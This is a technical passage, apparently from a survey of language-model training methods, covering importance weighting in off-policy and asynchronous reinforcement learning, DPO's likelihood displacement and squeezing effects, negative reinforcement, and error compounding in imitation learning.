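Truncated importance sampling keeps the whole-answer product but caps it at a value c. In the simplified model, a cap of 8 raises the ESS at 1,000 tokens from 8% to 24% of the batch and lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.84. At 4,000 tokens, the ESS rises from 0.005% to 6%, but the average weight drops to 0.28. The cap removes weight only from the answers whose probability has risen most under the current policy, which biases the estimate towards the old policy. Masking goes further and discards any answer whose weight exceeds the limit.

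Token-level weights, which PPO and GRPO use, avoid the product. In the simplified model, the ESS at each token is 99.75% of the batch, however long the answer is. These weights are biased because each ratio corrects for the choice of one token, but not for how often the current policy would reach the text before it or how the policy would continue afterwards.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, derive a bound on the resulting error for one answer:

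$$\lVert g_{\text{seq}} - g_{\text{tok}} \rVert \le |A|\,(e^{D}-1)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \rVert, \qquad D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |\log w_t|$$

Here g_seq is the gradient with the whole-answer weight and g_tok is the gradient with token weights. The bound is correctly zero when the two policies agree, but it is very loose for long answers. In the simplified model, D is about 40 at 1,000 tokens, and e^40 is about 10^17, so the bound gives no useful estimate of the error.

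Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives the whole answer one weight, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Taking the mean removes almost all the variance. At 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of this weight has a standard deviation of only 0.0016 in the simplified model. The weight therefore barely changes the size of the gradient and mainly determines which answers are clipped. The clipping limits have to be tight as a result, and Li, Li and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. The geometric mean is an importance weight only in a loose sense, because it doesn't turn an average over the old policy's answers into an average over the current policy's answers.

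Li, Li and colleagues propose another compromise, Selective Importance Sampling. At each position they find M, the largest ratio of any token there (in practice, of any token among the old policy's most probable ones). They accept the sampled token with probability w_t/M and give it a weight of 1, while a rejected token keeps its ratio. Accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution, and the researchers conclude that resetting their weights adds no bias. That holds for accepted tokens alone, but the gradient also includes the rejected ones. The expected weight over both outcomes is

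$$w_t\left(1 + \frac{1 - w_t}{M}\right)$$

which differs from w_t unless w_t is 1. If M is 2, a token with a ratio of 2 always passes the test and ends up with a weight of 1, while a token with a ratio of 0.5 gets 0.625 on average. The method thus pulls weights towards 1, which reduces variance at the cost of some bias, as the other approximations do.

### Training on delayed answers

Most off-policy data in reinforcement learning on language models come from an earlier version of the same model. Generating answers takes longer than learning from them, and a system that waits for the longest answer in each batch leaves processors idle. Asynchronous systems generate answers and train at the same time, so the model has usually changed by the time it learns from an answer. In timing runs on six processors by Li, Ling and colleagues, a synchronous update took 97 seconds and an asynchronous one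 took 26.

Huang and colleagues saw this kind of training fail when they trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using answers up to 10 updates old and whole-answer weights capped at 8. In an earlier comparison, that cap had delayed collapse longer than any other capping or masking rule they tried. The ESS first declined and then collapsed, so a few answers dominated each update. The KL divergence between the policy that generated the answers and the current policy then rose sharply, and training reward and test accuracy fell abruptly.

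This order of events fits the explanation that noisy updates caused the collapse, but a policy that moves quickly also lowers its own ESS, so the order doesn't establish the cause. Huang and colleagues tested the explanation with a method called Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO). It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ESS relative to its on-policy value, so the step halves when the ESS falls to a quarter of that value. It also chooses the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. With VCPO, the same model reached 71.6% at a maximum staleness of 10, against 72.0% for synchronous training and 40.2% before training, and used 31% less processor time than the synchronous run. Training remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old. A learning rate ten times smaller also prevented the collapse, but learning was slower and final accuracy lower.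 Reducing the step when the ESS was low therefore worked better than reducing it throughout, which supports the variance explanation.

*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with GRPO, which clips token ratios. On-policy training was stable, but as the samples became staler, GRPO clipped more tokens, entropy fell faster, and training became unstable and eventually collapsed. The most extreme ratios, high or low, belonged mainly to improbable tokens. Fixed limits of 0.8 and 1.2 therefore block many of the updates that keep entropy up by making rare tokens in correct answers more likely.

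Raising the upper limit improved their results and slowed the loss of entropy. But in Qu and colleagues' runs on very hard problems, the same change made entropy grow out of control, so the best limit evidently depends on the data. BAPO adjusts both limits before every update until tokens with positive advantages supply a set share of the loss. It beat GRPO and a fixed higher limit at each level of staleness that Xi and colleagues tested.

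Staleness can also slow learning without causing a collapse. Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B while limiting how many updates old its training answers could be. Early learning slowed as they raised this limit, most clearly at 8 updates. In their main comparison, asynchronous training averaged 36.3% on six mathematics benchmarks at its best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, against 41.1% for synchronous training. The gap was wider on problems where a smaller model could run code between reasoning steps, at 29.2% against 45.1%.

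Discarding surplus answers before training closed both gaps. An answer ages partly while the model is still writing it and partly while the finished answer waits in a queue. Ranking answers by total age and dropping the oldest raised the mathematics average to 39.2%. The average reached 41.3% when the ranking also accounted for how much the model's probabilities for the opening of the answer had changed since it was written. A long answer may span several model updates and still be about as probable as before.

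Li, Li and colleagues varied staleness by having Qwen3-8B-Base generate enough answers for 4, 8 or 16 updates at once, then training on one portion per update, so the oldest answers were 3, 7 or 15 updates old when used. Every run made 1,600 updates on portions of equal size. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with an upper clipping limit of 1.28, and SIS is Selective Importance Sampling.

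| Average accuracy (%) | 4 updates | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.05 | 49.14 | 48.58 |
| GRPO with SIS | 52.59 | 51.64 | 51.92 |
| DAPO | 51.24 | 51.54 | 48.81 |
| DAPO with SIS | 55.14 | 53.41 | 52.92 |
| GSPO | 52.44 | 50.12 | 49.03 |
| GSPO with SIS | 53.54 | 52.22 | 50.19 |

GSPO and DAPO lose two to three points between 4 and 16 updates, but GRPO loses less than half a point, which could easily be noise. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that staleness hurts every algorithm, but their GRPO result doesn't clearly support this. GRPO was the only one of the three with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which may have protected it.

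None of these runs collapsed, although their oldest answers were older than those in Huang and colleagues' failed run. The most likely reason is that Li, Li and colleagues used clipped token ratios or geometric means, whereas Huang and colleagues used the whole-answer product. But approximate weights don't guarantee stability. Capping the token ratios did not prevent collapse when Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with answers up to 12 updates old. They made this test as hard as possible by using hardware with unusually large numerical differences between generation and training.

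### Training without the ratio

In GRPO, the ratio scales the gradient and determines when to clip. Zhang and colleagues tested these two functions separately by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about making a target number from a given set of numbers, with two updates per batch of answers. Removing the scaling but keeping the clipping made almost no difference over 300 steps, while removing the clipping but keeping the scaling made training unstable. DAPO and GSPO also remained stable without the scaling. When Li, Li and colleagues removed both from GRPO, the model scored 47.3% on their mathematics benchmarks, against 49.1% with the standard version, which fits the view that clipping is the more important part.

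With two updates per batch, the current policy is nearly the same as the one that generated the answers, so the ratio has little to correct. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the ratio with a rule that ignores any answer whose geometric mean token probability exceeds 0.86. The rule cut training time because the system no longer had to recompute old probabilities, and training remained stable with up to 16 updates per batch. At 16 updates, the final reward on Countdown was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO.

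This rule discards the answers most typical of the policy, which seems to contradict the advice to stay close to its distribution. Zhang and colleagues justify it by showing that changing an outcome's probability from p to p + δ moves the whole distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same change in probability therefore moves the policy about 25 times as far at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. They discard only very probable answers because their model seldom samples improbable ones. Also discarding answers with a mean below 0.6 made no difference, but that is weak evidence about expert solutions, where improbable tokens are common.

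Training on fresh samples could also be unstable in these experiments. With one update per batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping never applies. In this setting, GRPO's reward rose at first but collapsed within 800 steps, whereas the likelihood rule kept training stable. Xi and colleagues' on-policy runs did not collapse, so on-policy training does not always fail without a limit on the size of updates.

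The tests with the oldest data come from Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*. They study objectives that never multiply the gradient by a ratio. The policy instead learns to match a target for how much each old answer's probability should change:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} - A(x,y)\right)^2\right]$$

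The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective holds the policy near μ. If every answer could meet its target exactly, its probability would change by a factor ρ = exp(A/β). Probabilities have to sum to 1, however, and Sakhi and colleagues show that the best achievable policy satisfies

$$\log \rho + \tau\rho = \frac{A}{\beta}$$

where τ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. When τ is positive, large advantages have far less effect than the exponential formula suggests. With A/β = 10 and τ = 1, the answer becomes about 8 times as probable, whereas the exponential gives a factor of 22,000. For strongly negative advantages, the two formulas nearly agree. Sakhi and colleagues call this implicit pessimism, because the policy does not stake everything on a few stale answers that happened to score well.

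The pessimism depends on how the algorithm centres the advantages. OAPL, an existing method of this type, uses a formula that in theory makes τ negative, so the policy reacts even more strongly than it would under the exponential. Its published implementation computes the advantages with a separate, much larger β, and Sakhi and colleagues argue that this accidentally restores the pessimism. They guarantee a τ of at least 1 by using the reward minus the group mean plus β.

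They compared this rule with OAPL's original formula on Qwen3-8B, using answers 32, 128 and 256 updates old. Their rule stayed more stable as the lag grew, while with OAPL's formula, entropy either collapsed or grew erratically. Training without importance weights can therefore work with answers hundreds of updates old. The experiment included no importance-weighted method, so it doesn't show that dropping the weights works better than keeping them. VCPO, which kept the weights, was also stable at a lag of 128 updates.

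### Rare correct answers

In all these delayed-training experiments, the model had recently been likely to write the answers it learned from. It had not been likely to write the rare successes that Setlur and colleagues collected on very hard problems. They report that importance-weighted reinforcement learning on these answers was often unstable. The weights either varied too much or needed clipping, which biased the gradient, and the reward could collapse or the model could memorise answers. They instead used parts of these answers as starting points, without training on the borrowed tokens.

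No choice of weight works well here. Sampling from a model until it succeeds draws from that model's distribution restricted to correct answers. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, each correct answer is 10,000 times as probable under the restricted distribution as under the original. The exact weight at the start of training is therefore 1/10,000, and the gradient is as weak as it would be if the policy had to find the answer alone.

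A simpler implementation divides by the base model's ordinary probability, which ignores the selection and gives a starting weight of 1. The gradient is then large enough to learn from, but the weight grows as the policy learns the answer, because its numerator is the policy's current probability of the answer. If training raises the probability of each of 50 tokens from 0.5 to 0.9, the whole-answer weight grows by a factor of 1.8^50, or about 6 × 10^12. Unless the weight is capped, this multiplies the next update by the same factor.

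## Pushing down answers the model would not give

Lowering the probability of a wrong answer brings little benefit if the policy almost never gives that answer. But the update also changes the probabilities of other answers, and it can make correct ones less likely. Reinforcement learning pushes down every sampled answer with a negative advantage, and preference training pushes down the worse answer in each pair.

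### What happens to the other answers

Lowering an answer's log-probability reverses the signs of the SFT gradient, so that answer's logit falls and every other answer's logit rises in proportion to that other answer's probability. In a variant of the earlier three-answer example, C is wrong, so B is the only right answer.

| Change in probability after a small step η | A (wrong, 0.900) | B (right, 0.099) | C (wrong, 0.001) |
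|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing down C | +0.073η | −0.071η | −0.002η |
| Pushing down A | −0.018η | +0.018η | +0.0001η |

C has almost no probability to give up. Pushing it down raises A's logit nine times as fast as B's, so A gains, and nearly all of its gain comes from B. In general, a small step against answer y changes the probability of any other answer i by

$$\Delta \pi_i \approx \eta\, \pi_i \Big(\pi_i + \pi_y - \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big)$$

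The sum of squares is the chance that two samples from the policy are the same answer, which here is 0.82. B becomes more likely only if its own probability and that of the rejected answer add up to more than 0.82. They add up to 0.1 if the rejected answer is C and to 0.999 if it is A. The sum of squares can never exceed the probability of the most likely answer, so pushing that answer down makes every other answer more likely.

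Log-probability has a ceiling of 0 but no floor. When training pushes an answer up, the push on its logit fades as its probability approaches 1, but when training pushes an answer down, the push approaches −1 as the answer becomes rarer. After about fifty steps of size 0.1 against C, its probability has dropped from 0.001 to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of B, the correct answer, has also dropped, from 0.099 to 0.001, so the policy has lost nearly all its accuracy. Fifty steps against A would instead have raised B to about 0.5.

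Sampling from the current policy limits this damage because it produces A 900 times as often as C. On average, pushing down A then adds 0.016η to B's probability, while pushing down C subtracts only 0.00007η. A fixed dataset lacks this protection because it can include C in every pass. GRPO's clipping also temporarily limits how far the probabilities of tokens in bad answers can fall.

### Direct Preference Optimization

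A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the goal of maximising reward with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The best policy π for that goal is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

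DPO then assumes that a judge prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ is the logistic function. The constant cancels in the difference. If s(y) stands for the remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), evaluated at answer y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\right], \qquad m_\theta = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$$

and the gradient is

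$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m_\theta)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with the same weight, σ(−m), which starts at one half and shrinks as the margin m grows.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. With β = 0.1, suppose the chosen answer loses 20 nats of log-probability and the rejected answer loses 60. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the chosen answer becomes about 500 million times less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a DPO run in which almost the whole margin came from the rejected side. The implicit reward, s, fell to −14.2 for the rejected answers and stayed within 0.1 of zero for the chosen ones.

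The shrinking weight slows the push, but only weakly. At β = 0.1, the gap in log-probability has to widen by 46 nats before the weight drops to 0.01. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, identifies this as the problem with "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability.

In their standard recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the reference model. They recommend fine-tuning that model on the chosen answers first if the pairs come from elsewhere, to reduce its mismatch with the data.

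### Where the probability goes

DPO would do no harm in the three-answer example. If B is chosen and C rejected, the two pushes on A's logit cancel, so B's logit rises, C's falls and A's stays the same. For longer answers, the cancellation is exact only through the first token where the two answers differ. After that, the model predicts each answer's tokens from a different context, so there can be no opposing push to cancel a push against an unlikely token.

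Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the result of such a push the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For a softmax classifier with fixed input features, they prove that a negative step always lowers the probability of its target and raises that of the most probable other option. They also find that the remaining options tend to lose more probability when the distribution is sharply peaked and the target is rare, as the formula above implies. They leave open how positive and negative pushes interact in a full language model.

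To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two public preference datasets, using models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Chosen answers, rejected answers and rephrasings of both eventually lost probability. To find where that probability had gone, they looked at the model's most probable next token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model had become more certain of whatever it already favoured, which they suggest could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

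A counterintuitive remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the model no longer finds the rejected answers unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Other answers also lost probability more slowly than in the normally trained model. These results support the squeezing explanation, although the additional training text may have helped in other ways.

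In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the same symptom likelihood displacement. The loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Their simplest experiment used a single training prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

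Squeezing alone cannot explain this, since both answers follow the same context. Razin and colleagues trace it to the vectors that the model uses to represent tokens. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the model's hidden state, and DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the vectors have a single dimension, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by +0.5, which changes the three logits by +0.5, −0.5 and −0.75. "No" rises relative to "Never", but "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

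For longer answers, their analysis leads to a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k \Big\rVert^2$$

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states at each position of the chosen and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict the loss.

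They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, training each on pairs of answers sampled from that model. Refusal rates fell instead, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favour of another. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, as did replacing the pairs with more distinct ones written by a range of other models.

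Sampling from the model is therefore not enough to make preference training safe. Ren and Sutherland's analysis implies that rejected answers should be likely under the model, and Razin and colleagues' implies that the two answers in a pair should differ clearly. Two answers sampled from a confident model are usually likely enough, but they are often too similar.

Changing the loss can also limit displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that one pass of DPO greatly reduced the probability of many chosen answers, while its alternative, SquaredPO, reduced it much less. It is less clear that new losses produce better models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple tests.

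### Whether the model should write its own pairs

The best-known case for on-policy preference data comes from Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They varied two things: how fresh the training samples were, and whether the algorithm pushed bad answers down or only pushed good ones up. They began with an artificial problem in which a policy writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and then trained language models with rewards based on answer length:

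| Setting | Highest reward | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Very short answers, rare under the reference model | Similar to the reference model's answers | Faster learning, higher reward |
| Skew Length | Very short answers, rare under the reference model | Mostly cut short, unlike the reference model's answers | Same, with a larger gap |
| Mode Length | Answers of average length, common under the reference model | Similar to the reference model's answers | Little or none |

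They conclude that on-policy sampling matters most when the reference model is unlikely to produce the high-reward answers. This is consistent with the advice to stay near the model's own distribution, because the policy moves toward those answers in small steps and each new batch is sampled from the current policy. The small steps work here because every slightly shorter answer earns slightly more reward. A problem that gives credit only for a fully correct solution does not reward such intermediate steps.

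Negative updates helped under the same condition. DPO beat supervised training on the chosen answers in the Min Length and Skew Length settings and roughly matched it in the Mode Length setting. It also outperformed it on two realistic preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. In the length experiments, DPO on freshly sampled pairs did best of all when the target was far away. The Skew Length result is also evidence that distant pairs can be useful, since DPO learned well from data that overlapped little with the reference model's answers.

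Tajwar and colleagues also saw displacement. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on AlpacaFarm, but raised the probability of the chosen answers in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. They suggest that the UltraFeedback pairs were easier to separate because they came from models of different ability, which fits Razin and colleagues' account.

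Their freshness tests mostly compared a model's current samples with its own slightly older ones. In the length experiments with PPO, they drew between 64 and 256 answers at a time and trained on 64 per update, so the answers were at most three updates old. These comparisons give little evidence about training on answers written by another model.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) made that comparison directly in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They ran DPO either on UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had written, or on pairs sampled from the model being trained, and labelled both sets with the same reward model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against reference answers.

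| Win rate (%) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models' pairs | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own pairs | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models' pairs, then more of them | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models' pairs, then own pairs | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 learned more from pairs of its own answers, while Zephyr at first learned more from other models' pairs and only afterwards from its own. The differences for Phi-2 are too small to add much. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied answers to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs high-quality answers near its own distribution. A simple explanation for Zephyr's result is that a model can't learn what a good answer looks like by choosing between two poor ones.

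Pairs from weak models can also work. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs whose chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 0.4 points higher on average than when trained on the Tülu 3 preference data, whose chosen answers were much better. The difference in quality within each pair was evidently enough to learn from, although this comparison does not isolate the effect of which models wrote the answers.

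*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested whether DPO's gains depend on which model writes the training answers. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 answers to each prompt in seven languages, and a reward model scored them. DPO used the best answer as the chosen one and an answer about two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one. The researchers then repeated the procedure with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model. They conclude that DPO's gains depend on the model writing its own answers, and that the difference is due to which model wrote the answers rather than how good they were.

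The scores support a weaker conclusion. Averaged over the seven languages in the multilingual runs, DPO raised EuroLLM-9B's benchmark score by 0.4 points with its own answers and by 0.2 with aya-3B's. Supervised training on only the best answers left the average unchanged with the model's own answers but lowered it by 6.8 points with aya-3B's. The experiment also can't separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of their quality, because the outside answers came from a smaller model and the researchers did not test the reverse direction.

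### Mistakes the model does make

Negative updates work well when they target mistakes the policy often makes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems by penalising only the wrong answers each model had just sampled. Both models improved on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, at every k tested, up to 256 for one model and 64 for the other. Qwen3-4B reached 94.0% on the MATH test set with one attempt, compared with 93.9% when trained with GRPO.

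Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on correct answers raised its single-attempt accuracy, but its pass@k fell below the untrained model's for k above 8. Penalising wrong answers kept entropy close to its starting level. Zhu and colleagues explain that suppressing a wrong token shifts probability to alternatives the model already considers plausible. The method therefore depends on the model having good alternatives, and it refines what the model knows while adding little that is new.

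Xi and colleagues derive an approximate rule for PPO-style updates that pushing down a likely token raises entropy, while pushing down an unlikely one lowers it. They tested this by loosening GRPO's lower clipping limit, which let more unlikely tokens from bad answers into the update. Accuracy fell and entropy collapsed faster. Tokens from bad answers already dominated the updates, partly because the model wrote longer answers to problems that were hard for it. *SPS* (2026) also identifies squeezing in GRPO and attributes it to negative updates on tokens with negligible probability.

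*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push only where it does harm. It treats most rejected answers as informative and reduces their gradient only once they have become very improbable. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses AsymRE, a method for samples from a different policy that weakens every negative update by lowering the baseline by a constant δ. If two of eight answers are correct, the usual advantages relative to the group mean are 0.75 for correct answers and −0.25 for incorrect ones. With δ = 0.1, they become 0.85 and −0.15. This is equivalent to adding SFT on every sample, right or wrong, with weight δ. The extra term averages to zero on samples from the current policy, but on samples from another policy it pulls the model towards that policy's answers, which keeps the model from drifting into regions that the data do not cover.

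## Errors that grow once a model leaves the expert's path

An expert's solution shows what to do after correct steps, so a model trained only on such solutions gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes. If it drops a minus sign in the third line of a proof, it has to continue from a line that the expert would not have written. The model's own actions can lead it into situations that differ from those it trained on. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift, or exposure bias in work on text generation.

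Better gradient estimates would not close the gap. With unlimited expert solutions, the SFT loss per step is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_*}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)\right]$$

The state s is the prompt plus everything that has happened so far, d* is the distribution of states the expert reaches, and a* is the expert's next step. A state that the expert never reaches has zero weight, so even the exact gradient has no term for it. The same parameters still determine what the model does in that state, but the loss is the same whether it does well or badly there.

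### How small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the classical analysis, which shows that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of a task's length. In this analysis, a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. At step t, the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε_t, measured in the states that the expert reaches, and ε is the average of ε_t over all steps.

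Until its first disagreement, the learner is in the same states as the expert, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the training error gives no guarantee about the learner's behaviour, and each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself, may cost up to 1 more than the expert's. If C(π) is a policy's expected total cost, then

$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$$

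Some tasks do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. With ε = 0.001, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

### Labelling the states the learner visits

Ross and colleagues propose Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), an algorithm in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches. The algorithm first trains a policy on the expert's runs. It then runs that policy, records what the expert would have done in each state, adds these labels to the dataset and trains again on everything collected so far. After many rounds, it keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The expert can also take some of the steps in early rounds, when a weak policy would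 otherwise reach states that a better one never would.

To see why this helps, let C_t be the expected cost when the learner takes the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Then C_0 is the expert's cost, C_T is the learner's, and

$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t - C_{t-1}\right) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\,\varepsilon_t = uT\varepsilon$$

The runs used to compute C_t and C_{t−1} differ only in whether the learner or the expert acts at step t. The expert takes all later steps in both, so a disagreement at step t adds at most u to the total cost, where u is the largest increase that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error rates ε_t are now measured on the states the learner itself reaches.

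The recoverability condition is that u stays small as tasks get longer. When it holds, the bound grows only linearly with T. For example, u is small when a driver drifts towards the edge of the road, because the driver can usually steer back within a few steps. If the car goes over a cliff, the driver can't recover, so u is close to T and the bound is again of order T²ε.

The ε in DAgger's guarantee also differs from the ε in the bound for plain imitation. DAgger's ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states visited during training, including those reached after mistakes. An expert's recoveries may be harder to imitate than its ordinary behaviour, so DAgger's bound is not necessarily smaller.

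### When length drops out

A mathematics problem marked only right or wrong has a total loss of at most 1, which reduces the bound for plain imitation from T²ε to Tε. For a fixed ε, this bound still grows with the solution's length, T. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how quickly errors shrink as the number of expert solutions rises, and found that the dependence on length can disappear.

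They analysed behaviour cloning with log-loss, which is SFT under another name. For a deterministic expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where J is expected reward, R is the highest possible total reward, n is the number of expert solutions, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. With 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 solutions, the learner loses at most 0.85% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

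The proof works with whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. They pass through the same states until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control, and a small ρ on the expert's runs guarantees a small ρ on the learner's. Minimising the log-loss is maximum-likelihood estimation over entire runs, which keeps ρ to at most the order of log|Π|/n, however long the runs are. A run with a disagreement loses at most R. One mistake can still ruin the rest of a run, but for ρ to stay within this bound, the error rate per step has to fall as runs get longer.

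This requires that the model can represent the expert exactly and that the number of candidate policies does not grow with the length of the task. The second condition is plausible when the same parameters choose every step, as in a transformer. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, so the error depends on length again. If the expert is stochastic, the error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, but it still does not depend on length when R is fixed.

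Under the same assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training can improve on this guarantee for every task, but querying can still help on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns this task from a few runs, while the number of runs offline imitation needs can be made arbitrarily large.

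Their experiments supported the theory in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where the gap between learner and expert stayed about the same or shrank as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. But the gap grew with length in the experiment closest to language modelling, in which a small transformer had to close open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert, and found that the expert network's weights grew with sequence length. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests longer reasoning may be harder to imitate even when one set of parameters handles every step.

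### An expert that makes mistakes

If imitation is so effective, it is puzzling that having a teacher score the learner's own answers often works better in practice, even when learner and teacher share an architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, explain this by dropping the assumption that the expert's data are clean. The learner sees a noisy expert,

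$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

which follows the clean expert π* with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. The learner has to match the clean expert.

In a fixed dataset, each noisy action changes the states that follow it. With a noise rate of η = 0.01 per step, about 37% of 100-step runs contain no noisy step, but only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps does. The data therefore contain almost no evidence of how the noise-free expert would act late in a long solution without noisy steps. If the learner generates the run and the noisy expert only labels its states, noise can make a label wrong without changing which states the run visits.

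Sriraman and colleagues turn this into bounds on D, the squared Hellinger distance between the runs of the learner and those of the clean expert. This is a measure of how much two distributions differ, and a small D guarantees a small loss of reward. Up to constant factors,

$$D_{\text{offline}} \lesssim \frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{T+2}}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad D_{\text{online}} \lesssim \frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{2}}\cdot D_{\text{labels}}$$

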